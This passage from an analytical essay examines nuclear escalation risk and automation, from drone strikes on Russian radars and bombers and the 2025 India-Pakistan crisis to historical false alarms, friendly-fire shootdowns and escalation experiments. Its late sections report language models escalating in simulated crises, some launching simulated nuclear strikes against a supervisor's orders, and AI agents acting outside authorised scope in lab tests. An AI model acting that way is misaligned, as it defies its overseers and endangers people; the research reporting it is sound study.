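A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the radars at Armavir and Orsk both monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. According to Acton's calculations in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024), this is plausible only for Armavir. That radar could probably detect ballistic missiles over Crimea and a small part of southern Ukraine, but Ukraine's American-supplied missiles were already getting through. The Orsk radar is too far away to help Russia in Ukraine at all. By the logic of the earlier radar example,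 an attack with no apparent conventional purpose should alarm the defender more, so the failed attack on Orsk was more provocative than the one on Armavir.

Liang reports that on 3 June a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" to the attacks and accused the United States of failing to restrain Ukraine. American officials had themselves complained to Ukraine. Acton nevertheless wrote on 6 June that Moscow had said nothing about the attacks, probably out of embarrassment.

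Russia's doctrine already allowed a nuclear response to attacks on infrastructure that its nuclear forces need, but Russia did not use that option. This is consistent with Acton's view that nuclear use would be disproportionate and therefore unlikely. He thought Russia might make more threats or raise its alert level to discourage further attacks. He also thought the warning system had enough redundancy to absorb the loss, so Russian leaders never had to decide how to act while their sensors were blinded.

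### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) launched small drones at Russian air bases from trucks driven close to the bases. The SSU's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis* describes how its agents set up a haulage company in Russia and hid 150 drones in wooden cabins. Vialko's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk, later gave the number as 117. Both figures could be right if some drones never took off.

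The SSU claimed that it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them beyond repair. Independent counts of destroyed aircraft are much lower and agree closely. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) lists seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium bombers and a cargo plane. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the same eleven bombers, based on satellite images, and mentions reported damage to one more Tu-95.

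Satellite images show burnt-out aircraft more clearly than small holes. Each drone carried only 1.6 kilograms of explosive, so some could have damaged aircraft without leaving a mark visible from space. CEPA's *The Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* cites an open-source estimate of at least 22 aircraft destroyed or damaged. Russia's official position understates the destruction. Ryabkov said the aircraft were damaged but not destroyed and that Russia would restore them, according to Reuters' *Russia says it will repair bombers damaged by Ukraine's drones* (2025).

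Maliuk also said that Ukraine had destroyed a third of Russia's strategic aviation, but the 41 aircraft include radar, tanker and cargo planes. Russia lost about 13% of its Tu-95MS bombers, based on analysts' estimate a month earlier that it had 52 in service. The effect on its nuclear arsenal was smaller still. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,600 warheads deployed on land-based and submarine missiles and only about 200 at bomber bases, so even losing every bomber would have left it with most of its ability to retaliate.

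### Whether software guided the drones that lost their signal

The SSU says that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to follow a planned route and set off their warheads automatically on reaching "a specific target". A drone can do this without recognising an aircraft. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) identifies the navigation software as ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, which can keep a drone on course when its pilot temporarily loses contact.

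CFR's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* relays claims that Ukraine trained image-recognition algorithms on pictures of Russian aircraft in museums, and Chatham House adds that this was to help the drones hit weak spots. If so, the software could have provided terminal guidance, correcting the last few metres of a drone's flight towards a parked bomber. But Janes thinks that operators probably took manual control near the targets, and Maliuk said that the SSU's best drone pilots carried out the attack.

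An autopilot probably helped some drones continue after they lost their signal, but there is no good evidence that AI caused a large share of the damage. Ukraine has not said how many drones lost their signal or how many of those hit anything. The published videos can't show this either, because a drone without a signal could not send video of its final approach. The trucks probably mattered more than AI, because they brought cheap, short-range drones to bases thousands of kilometres from the front and avoided Russia's border defences.

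The drones took off from trucks inside Russia, so the attack falls outside the condition in Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine about massive drone launches, which covers only drones that cross the border. The condition about infrastructure that nuclear forces need fits better, though Russia could retaliate without the targeted aircraft.

President Putin told President Trump on 4 June that Russia would have to respond, according to NV's *Ukraine took out 20 Russian bombers, U.S. says* (2025). The best-documented change in Russia's nuclear forces was the relocation of its bombers. Kristensen and colleagues report that most Tu-95s now appear at Ukrainka, in the Russian Far East, and that Russia has dispersed the newer Tu-160s, which no longer use Belaya, one of the bases hit. Russia had also moved bombers after earlier attacks. In August 2023, after a drone destroyed a Tu-22M3 at Soltsy, Russia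 sent the other bombers from that base to Olenegorsk in the Arctic, where Spider's Web later destroyed four Tu-95s.

Theorists worry that an opponent could misread precautions like these. The moves don't seem to have alarmed the United States, perhaps because the reason for them was so obvious. Gathering most of Russia's bombers of one type at a single base protects them from Ukraine, but it also makes them easier to destroy for any country that can reach that base.

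Probable Ukrainian drone strikes also damaged two bases for dual-capable Iskander missiles in early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues found holes in the roofs of several missile shelters and no sign of repairs a year later. Russia would presumably have moved faster to repair the shelters if it had seen the damage as a threat to its nuclear forces.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not have mistaken a Ukrainian attack for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. But India and Pakistan each have about 170 warheads. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it said terrorists used.

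According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the fighting that followed was the first in which India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, and the two used drones against each other on this scale. India avoided Pakistani military targets in its first strikes, but by 10 May it was attacking air bases with missiles and drones, and Pakistan was attacking Indian bases in return.

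The most sensitive target was Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi. It is near the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces (Kimball and Liang, *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, 2025). An American official told The New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was losing its nuclear command, and that Pakistan could have read the strike as a warning that India could destroy that command (The Week, *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US*, 2025). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed in December that the strike had damaged the base and injured personnel (The Hitavada, *Pak's Foreign Minister confirms India's strikes on Nur Khan Air Base*, 2025).

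Some of the missiles India fired that day were BrahMos cruise missiles. India says they carry only conventional warheads, but Pakistan believes they can carry nuclear ones, according to BusinessWorld. Outlook India's *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike* reports that Rana Sanaullah, a Pakistani government adviser, later said the military had only 30 or 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan was nuclear. A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, so it would have been about 30 to 45 kilometres away when the assessment began.

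Sanaullah had a political interest in making India look reckless, and Dar had one in making Pakistan look responsible. Dar told Reuters days after the strike that any alarm abroad was overblown. Either way, Pakistan didn't have to decide on a nuclear response before the missile landed. Waiting for the explosion is usually safer, but harder to rely on when the missile might kill the people who would order a response.

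Pakistan's nuclear signals were ambiguous. Its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the arsenal. Malay Mail's *Pakistan's defence minister rejects claims of nuclear discussions after military operation* (2025) reports that the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place or was planned. An analyst quoted by BusinessWorld thought the announcement of the meeting might have been an indirect request for outside mediation. A ceasefire began that afternoon, after American officials had spent days calling both governments.

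AI had no clear role in the exchange. Cruise missiles don't need it to reach an air base. The exchange also involved many drones, but the public evidence doesn't show that any of them selected its own target. The exchange does show how two governments behaved when precise weapons let each strike deep inside the other's territory without sending pilots across the border.

### The missile India fired by mistake

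On 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian BrahMos flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border, killing nobody. India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry later found that officers had not followed procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate.

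The missile's guidance steered it across the border, but nothing public suggests that AI caused the launch. The timing probably did more than any safeguard to prevent escalation. India and Pakistan were not in a crisis in March 2022, so a single missile heading for open country looked more like a mistake than the start of a war. If the same missile had flown towards Rawalpindi on the night of 10 May 2025, Pakistan would have had little reason to believe India that the launch was an accident.

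### How much the calm outcomes prove

These cases could mean that the nuclear threshold is sturdier than the theory suggests. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after losing bombers and part of a warning radar, even though its doctrine gave it an argument for doing so. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons after a missile landed near its nuclear headquarters. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) describes the country as keeping its doctrine deliberately ambiguous. The Stimson Center finds that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan, and that both sides tried to control escalation.

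McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, reaches a similar conclusion from 30 interviews with experts and former officials in the two countries. She argues that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation. The interviewees already knew the crisis had ended peacefully, which may have made it seem more controllable than it felt at the time.

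The other reading is that a few cases with limited damage reveal little about a fast, large attack. No government in these cases had reason to think it was about to lose most of its arsenal. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and India did not strike Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. The attacks therefore never created the situation that worries theorists most, in which a government fears that within an hour it will be unable to retaliate.

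Even if the cases were all comparable, five would be a small sample and would favour the optimists only slightly. Suppose the chance of nuclear use in such an incident is 10% under one theory and 0.1% under another. Under the first theory, five independent incidents would still have a 59% chance of all ending without nuclear use. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should now give the safer one a probability of about 63%.

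The sample is also biased. No war between nuclear-armed states has led to the use of nuclear weapons, so researchers can't compare crises that ended without nuclear use with ones that didn't to find out which warning signs mattered. They also know little about how close each crisis came to nuclear use, because the records of what leaders said to each other are mostly secret.

Attackers' choice of targets also biases the record. Governments are more likely to order attacks that they expect the opponent to tolerate. India began with sites that it could describe as terrorist camps, and in 2024 the United States restricted Ukraine's use of American weapons inside Russia. The attacks that leaders considered most dangerous are missing because nobody carried them out. Their absence may be evidence that deterrence works, but it makes the remaining cases a poor guide to what would happen if deterrence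 failed.

Leaders who accept the first reading could also take risks that prove it wrong. McClafferty argues that confidence in nuclear stability led India and Pakistan to take greater conventional risks. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would strike again after any new terrorist attack and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, explains that Pakistan sees this language as an attempt to make it bear the burden of escalation while India keeps its freedom to attack. Al Jazeera's *Why has Pakistan launched a new rocket command after India conflict?* reports that Pakistan has since created a separate command for conventional missiles. The command could give Pakistan more ways to respond without nuclear weapons, but it also prepares the country for a larger exchange of missiles that radar operators can't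 tell apart from nuclear-armed ones.

In the 2019 crisis, India bombed one suspected militant camp and no military bases. In 2025 it hit air bases across Pakistan. If the next crisis starts at that level, leaders will be considering more severe attacks than those so far, and the peaceful outcomes of past crises won't show whether such attacks would also end peacefully.

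## Accidents and false alarms in automated weapons

In a crisis, leaders rely on automated warning systems to detect an attack, and air-defence crews rely on similar software to recognise a target within a minute or two. Both kinds of system have contributed to serious mistakes. Most of the well-known cases date from 1960 to 2003 and involved no machine learning, but they are the best available evidence of how people behave when they must decide quickly whether to trust a computer.

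### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the moon rising over Norway, and its computer interpreted the echoes as missiles. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that NORAD received a report, with 99.9% certainty, of a massive Soviet attack. Real missiles would have arrived in perhaps 15 minutes.

The radar had detected a real object, but its designers had not programmed the computer to reject echoes from the moon. The computer's certainty accounted only for the possibilities they had thought of. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, and matching the echo to a more recent pulse would have made the moon seem far closer than it was.

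According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular history article, the computer put the missiles 3,500 kilometres away. This puzzled Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, because the radar returns suggested the missiles were over Siberia. The computer also couldn't predict where they would land, and it reported far more than the four long-range missiles American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had. The article adds that a radar at Fylingdales, in England, could not confirm the attack, which is misleading because that radar did not open until 1963. Slemon also doubted the attack because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week.

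On 9 November 1979, NORAD's own simulation of a large Soviet attack got into its live warning computers, which were designed to pass such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memo to President Carter published by the National Security Archive. The data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union made people sceptical from the start.

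Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the computers showed missiles from a Soviet submarine, and those might have landed within about ten minutes. Spending eight minutes is acceptable if the missiles come from Siberia, but here it would have used up most of the available time.

Accounts of the 1979 false alarm disagree about its cause. UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel who loaded a war-games tape, the Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician with a training tape, and GAO, which audits the government for Congress, mentioned only "test data". UPI also says Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to call the president when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. But in a press report from the time, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), officials said the alert had not seemed urgent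 enough to notify senior leaders. The Brzezinski episode may have happened during a different false alarm.

In June 1980, a faulty chip caused two more false alerts, and bomber crews started their engines. According to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that automated warnings might occasionally mislead, but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 1979 data simulated an unambiguous attack. In 1981, GAO reported that changes at NORAD should prevent both kinds of error.

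The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when sunlight reflecting off clouds led a satellite warning system to report one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass warnings up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says he instead reported a false alarm. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

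Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first because, on the Soviet timings described earlier, radar would have picked up a real attack only about 15 minutes after the satellites did. The small number of missiles was a better reason for doubt, but it wouldn't have helped at NORAD in 1979, when the simulated attack was large. Petrov did not control any missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

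Slemon and Petrov both drew on information that wasn't in their computers, such as the size of the Soviet arsenal or what an American attack would probably look like, and they had time to do so.

### Air defences that shot down friends and civilians

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024).

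One possible explanation for the crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was descending is that Aegis changed its track number without alerting them. When they asked about the old number, the computer may already have reassigned it to an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Another is that someone misread the airliner's falling distance as falling altitude. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer, RCA, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s but was overruled.

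Holding fire could also have been dangerous. A year earlier, the crew of another American warship, the USS Stark, had not fired at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship with missiles and killed 37 sailors.

The crew of the Vincennes made a mistake even though their computer was right, but in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the crews believed a computer that was wrong. During the invasion of Iraq, a battery of Patriots, the US Army's air-defence missiles, tracked a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

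The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's radio query with a coded reply, had a fault that the jet's crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded a second set of codes, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from America. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on models from around the world rather than those Iraq had, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry also found that the US Army had trained battery crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

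Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery, causing no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explains that an attempt to make the system safer contributed to this death. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could check again before firing, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. When interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the first one available fired. With no ballistic missile to find, its missile homed in on the F/A-18.

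The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule largely ended Patriot's role in the war, but Iraq happened to fire no more of these missiles.

Ding counts these three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements. But coalition aircraft made tens of thousands of flights, and Patriot fired on almost none of them. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even a low error rate produced a large share of wrong targets, as with the detector searching for a few launchers among a thousand objects.

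### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Tight coupling requires central control and fixed procedures because there is no time to improvise, but complexity requires people on the spot who understand the problem and can depart from those procedures. An organisation can't fully meet both demands, so Perrow considered such accidents "normal", meaning that they follow from the system's structure even if nobody is negligent.

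Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), arguing that extra safeguards can add complexity and that blame and secrecy stop organisations from learning from close calls. The Patriot launchers on standby fit the first point well. NORAD's 1979 alarm fits Perrow's wider theory because, according to Ding, the test data coincided with a momentary circuit failure at a ground station.

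High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations operate dangerous, complex systems for years with very few accidents. Their examples include aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control. These organisations study small errors before they become large ones, and in an emergency they defer to whoever has the most relevant experience, regardless of rank. Hawley accepts much of both theories. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents but also says that Patriot units fell well short of high reliability. A general described the Patriot operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted the automatic mode more and gave its operators less training.

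Ding thinks both schools start too late, after the weapon is in service. Under the Pentagon's usual method, developers set the requirements first and heard from operators near the end, when changes were expensive. Exercises had revealed Patriot's identification problems before 2003. In 1991, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran kept a Patriot battery from stopping an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers knew about the error and had written a correction, so it is hard to call the accident unavoidable.

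This is a useful correction, but Ding's evidence is three American accidents and one success, the software that planned flights for the 2021 Kabul airlift. Cases chosen because something went wrong can't show how often the same method produced safe weapons. Perrow's theory has a different weakness, which is that it gives no accident rate, so even decades without an accident would be consistent with it.

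The high-reliability argument is less reassuring for nuclear warning than for aircraft carriers, because a carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times and can learn from each bad landing. Warning crews can practise with simulations, but none has ever handled a real nuclear attack.

### "Flash war"

On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5% or 6% in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to regulators, one large trader's program was selling contracts in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The fall stopped after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds.

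Paul Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which opposing weapons react to each other in a similar way. Each side can test its own software, but not against the other's, which is secret. If both sides' weapons answered every shot with two, the tenth reply to one stray shot would be a volley of 1,024. The F-16 that fired at the Patriot battery shows how quickly one reaction can prompt another, even between allies, though in that case a pilot decided to fire.

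The comparison with the stock market exaggerates the speed of war. Trading programs can exchange ten replies in well under a second, but if each volley takes five minutes to arrive, ten replies take 50 minutes, which is long enough for a telephone call between the two sides. Launchers also run out of missiles. A government can also let its weapons shoot down incoming missiles automatically but not attack the ships that fired the missiles. The comparison is strongest for cyber weapons, which come closest to the market's speed.

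In other ways the comparison is too optimistic. No authority can pause both sides' weapons the way an exchange can halt everyone's trading. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed, whereas the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 flash crash. There is no public record of a flash war, so the argument rests on reasoning about how such systems might interact.

### What learned systems add

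After the Tornado shootdown, investigators identified a specific fault in the software, its overly broad criteria, and recommended better ones. A neural network has no list of criteria to inspect. Engineers can retrain it on the images it got wrong, but it may still fail on slightly different ones, and retraining can introduce new errors.

Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses. Ordinary software can share faults too. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for a Houthi cruise missile. Both airmen ejected safely. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system was not working and the sailors on watch didn't know. A Navy officer said that the related software problem existed across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting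 the Aegis combat system. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to poor training opportunities, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the software. A shared fault in a learned model could be harder to find.

Some false alarms are accidental, as when a warning radar mistook the moon for a missile attack, but an opponent who understands a learned detector could deliberately create inputs that make it report a false attack or miss a real one. Repeated false alarms might make crews ignore the system. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several laboratory tests, though these agents were not weapons.

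Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that operators can't make up for software that is opaque or easy to deceive, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. The Vincennes and Patriot cases support this, but certification is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. Before the Vincennes shootdown, crews in Aegis trials could often guess when a threat would appear and from which direction.

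### A small and lopsided record

The false alarms at Thule in 1960, at NORAD in November 1979 and twice in June 1980, and in Petrov's bunker in 1983 all ended without a launch, but five harmless outcomes are too few to show that the risk was low. Other false alarms may still be secret. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes how officers convened an emergency conference on 3 October 1979 after a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile. Far less is public about Soviet alarms, and almost nothing is public about Chinese ones.

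Human doubt may also be less reliable than the nuclear record suggests. No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so everyone who dismissed a warning was right. An officer who ignored every alarm without checking would have been right every time too. Petrov's belief that a real attack would be large has never been tested against a small one.

A list of automation accidents involving conventional weapons leaves out the mistakes that people make without much automation. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti fighter reportedly shot down three American F-15s after misidentifying them, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. To tell whether automated identification makes such mistakes more or less common, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft were correctly left alone by crews with it and by crews without it.

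## Experiments on escalation with people and with language models

Experiments can create situations that are too rare in history to study, such as a nuclear threat backed by an automatic launch system. Researchers can also change one detail at a time, which nobody can do in a real crisis. None of these studies observed a weapon, because the people in them answered questionnaires or played games with nothing at stake, and the language models produced text.

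### Threats backed by an automatic launch system

A government's threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the government's own destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel, because the other driver then knows that he must swerve himself to avoid a crash. In theory, an automatic launch system makes a leader's threat believable in the same way, because it would fire even if the leader had changed his mind.

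Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people who are threatened find such threats more convincing. Their scenario was a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some participants read that Putin would keep the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

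In the first survey, of 800 members of the British public, an explicit threat had a large effect with or without automation. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line rose from 35% to 56%, and the share willing to cross it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation strengthened both effects. People who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11%. They also put the chance of a mistaken launch 13 points higher.

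Some of this may have come from the wording, which stressed that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left that sentence out. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then tested the milder wording on 117 members of the British parliament. On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat under Putin's control, and 39% after the automated one. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, and the MPs did not expect significantly more accidents with automation either. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly 10 MPs.

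Oddly, automation made a threat more effective without making it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system and so given more weight to the worst case, or that they may have thought an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. The result could also be due to chance. The MPs answered on three measures, and if these were independent and automation affected none of them, at least one would still pass the usual 5% significance test about 14% of the time.

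These results give a government less reason to automate its launch system than they first seem to. Compared with the vague warning, the automated threat raised the MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, while an explicit threat under Putin's control raised it by 0.39. A leader could therefore get about 70% of the effect by making an explicit threat and keeping control of his weapons. Explicit threats also worked against Russia by making the public see it as more dangerous, support more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

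The experiment also gave the automated threat credibility that it would rarely have in practice, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to reveal its system, which the Soviet Union did not do with Perimeter, and convince its opponent that it was on. The opponent could still suspect a hidden off switch.

### War games with human players

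Survey participants react to a fixed story, whereas players in a war game face an opponent who also reacts to them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which people played governments in a future crisis in East Asia and both sides had autonomous forces. The speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had.

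The signalling fits Schelling's argument, since giving a weapon more freedom is a small version of throwing away the steering wheel. But signalling this way would be harder outside a game, where an opponent usually can't see which mode a weapon is in. The escalation is harder to interpret. RAND's game shows one way fast weapons could act too fast for the people in charge to keep up, but its designers decided how fast the weapons were and what they would do. One game also can't show how often escalation would happen, or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower weapons.

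Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a larger set of games to study cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The players were military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, many of those who could hack into their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Experienced people therefore sometimes use nuclear weapons in games, which matters when interpreting games in which language models do the same.

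### How far people trust a machine's answer

Automation bias has come up several times as an explanation for accidents, but it is hard to tell afterward whether the crew trusted the computer too much or had no time to check it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn measured the bias directly by testing 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system.

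People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and on whether participants had read that the AI adviser was highly competent or well tested.

If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make operators worse at catching errors, by giving them confidence in the system without teaching them where it fails. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than following the same people through training. Their participants were also members of the public, whereas real crews are better trained but under much more pressure, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

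Following a machine is sometimes the right choice. Suppose software identifies 95 of 100 aircraft correctly and a person working alone identifies 80. Someone who always accepts the software's answer will do better than someone who ignores it, but will repeat all five of its errors. If those five aircraft are airliners, the higher overall accuracy hardly makes up for the errors. People therefore need to know when to disagree with the software, and an experiment that only counted how often they followed it would not measure that skill.

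### Early experiments with language models

Language models can play through thousands of simulated crises, which makes them attractive to researchers and possibly to military planners. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run the governments of invented countries. Each model chose from actions such as trade agreements, cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare.

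Those models are now several generations old. In 2025 Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with 12 newer ones, including o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. According to Fujimoto and Benz, better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This suggests that the behaviour wasn't just a weakness of early models. The results don't show how often it would occur in military software, which would have different instructions and might not offer a nuclear strike as an option.

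### A nuclear crisis played by three models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. A turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
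2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move and then chose its real one, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both real moves at once and updated the score.

The models chose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Ten involved nuclear weapons, though some of those were only warnings or threats. Each move had a hidden number up to 1,000 that the program used to calculate the score.

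| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. Each percentage is based on only 14 cases, so 7% is one case.

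Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never did so. Gemini deliberately started a strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said that the enemy was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached the same level twice, but only because random accidents built into the game escalated the moves it had chosen, a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. At 10% per move, ten such moves would produce at least one accident about 65% of the time. Payne chose these odds, so the accidents don't show how often real ones would happen.

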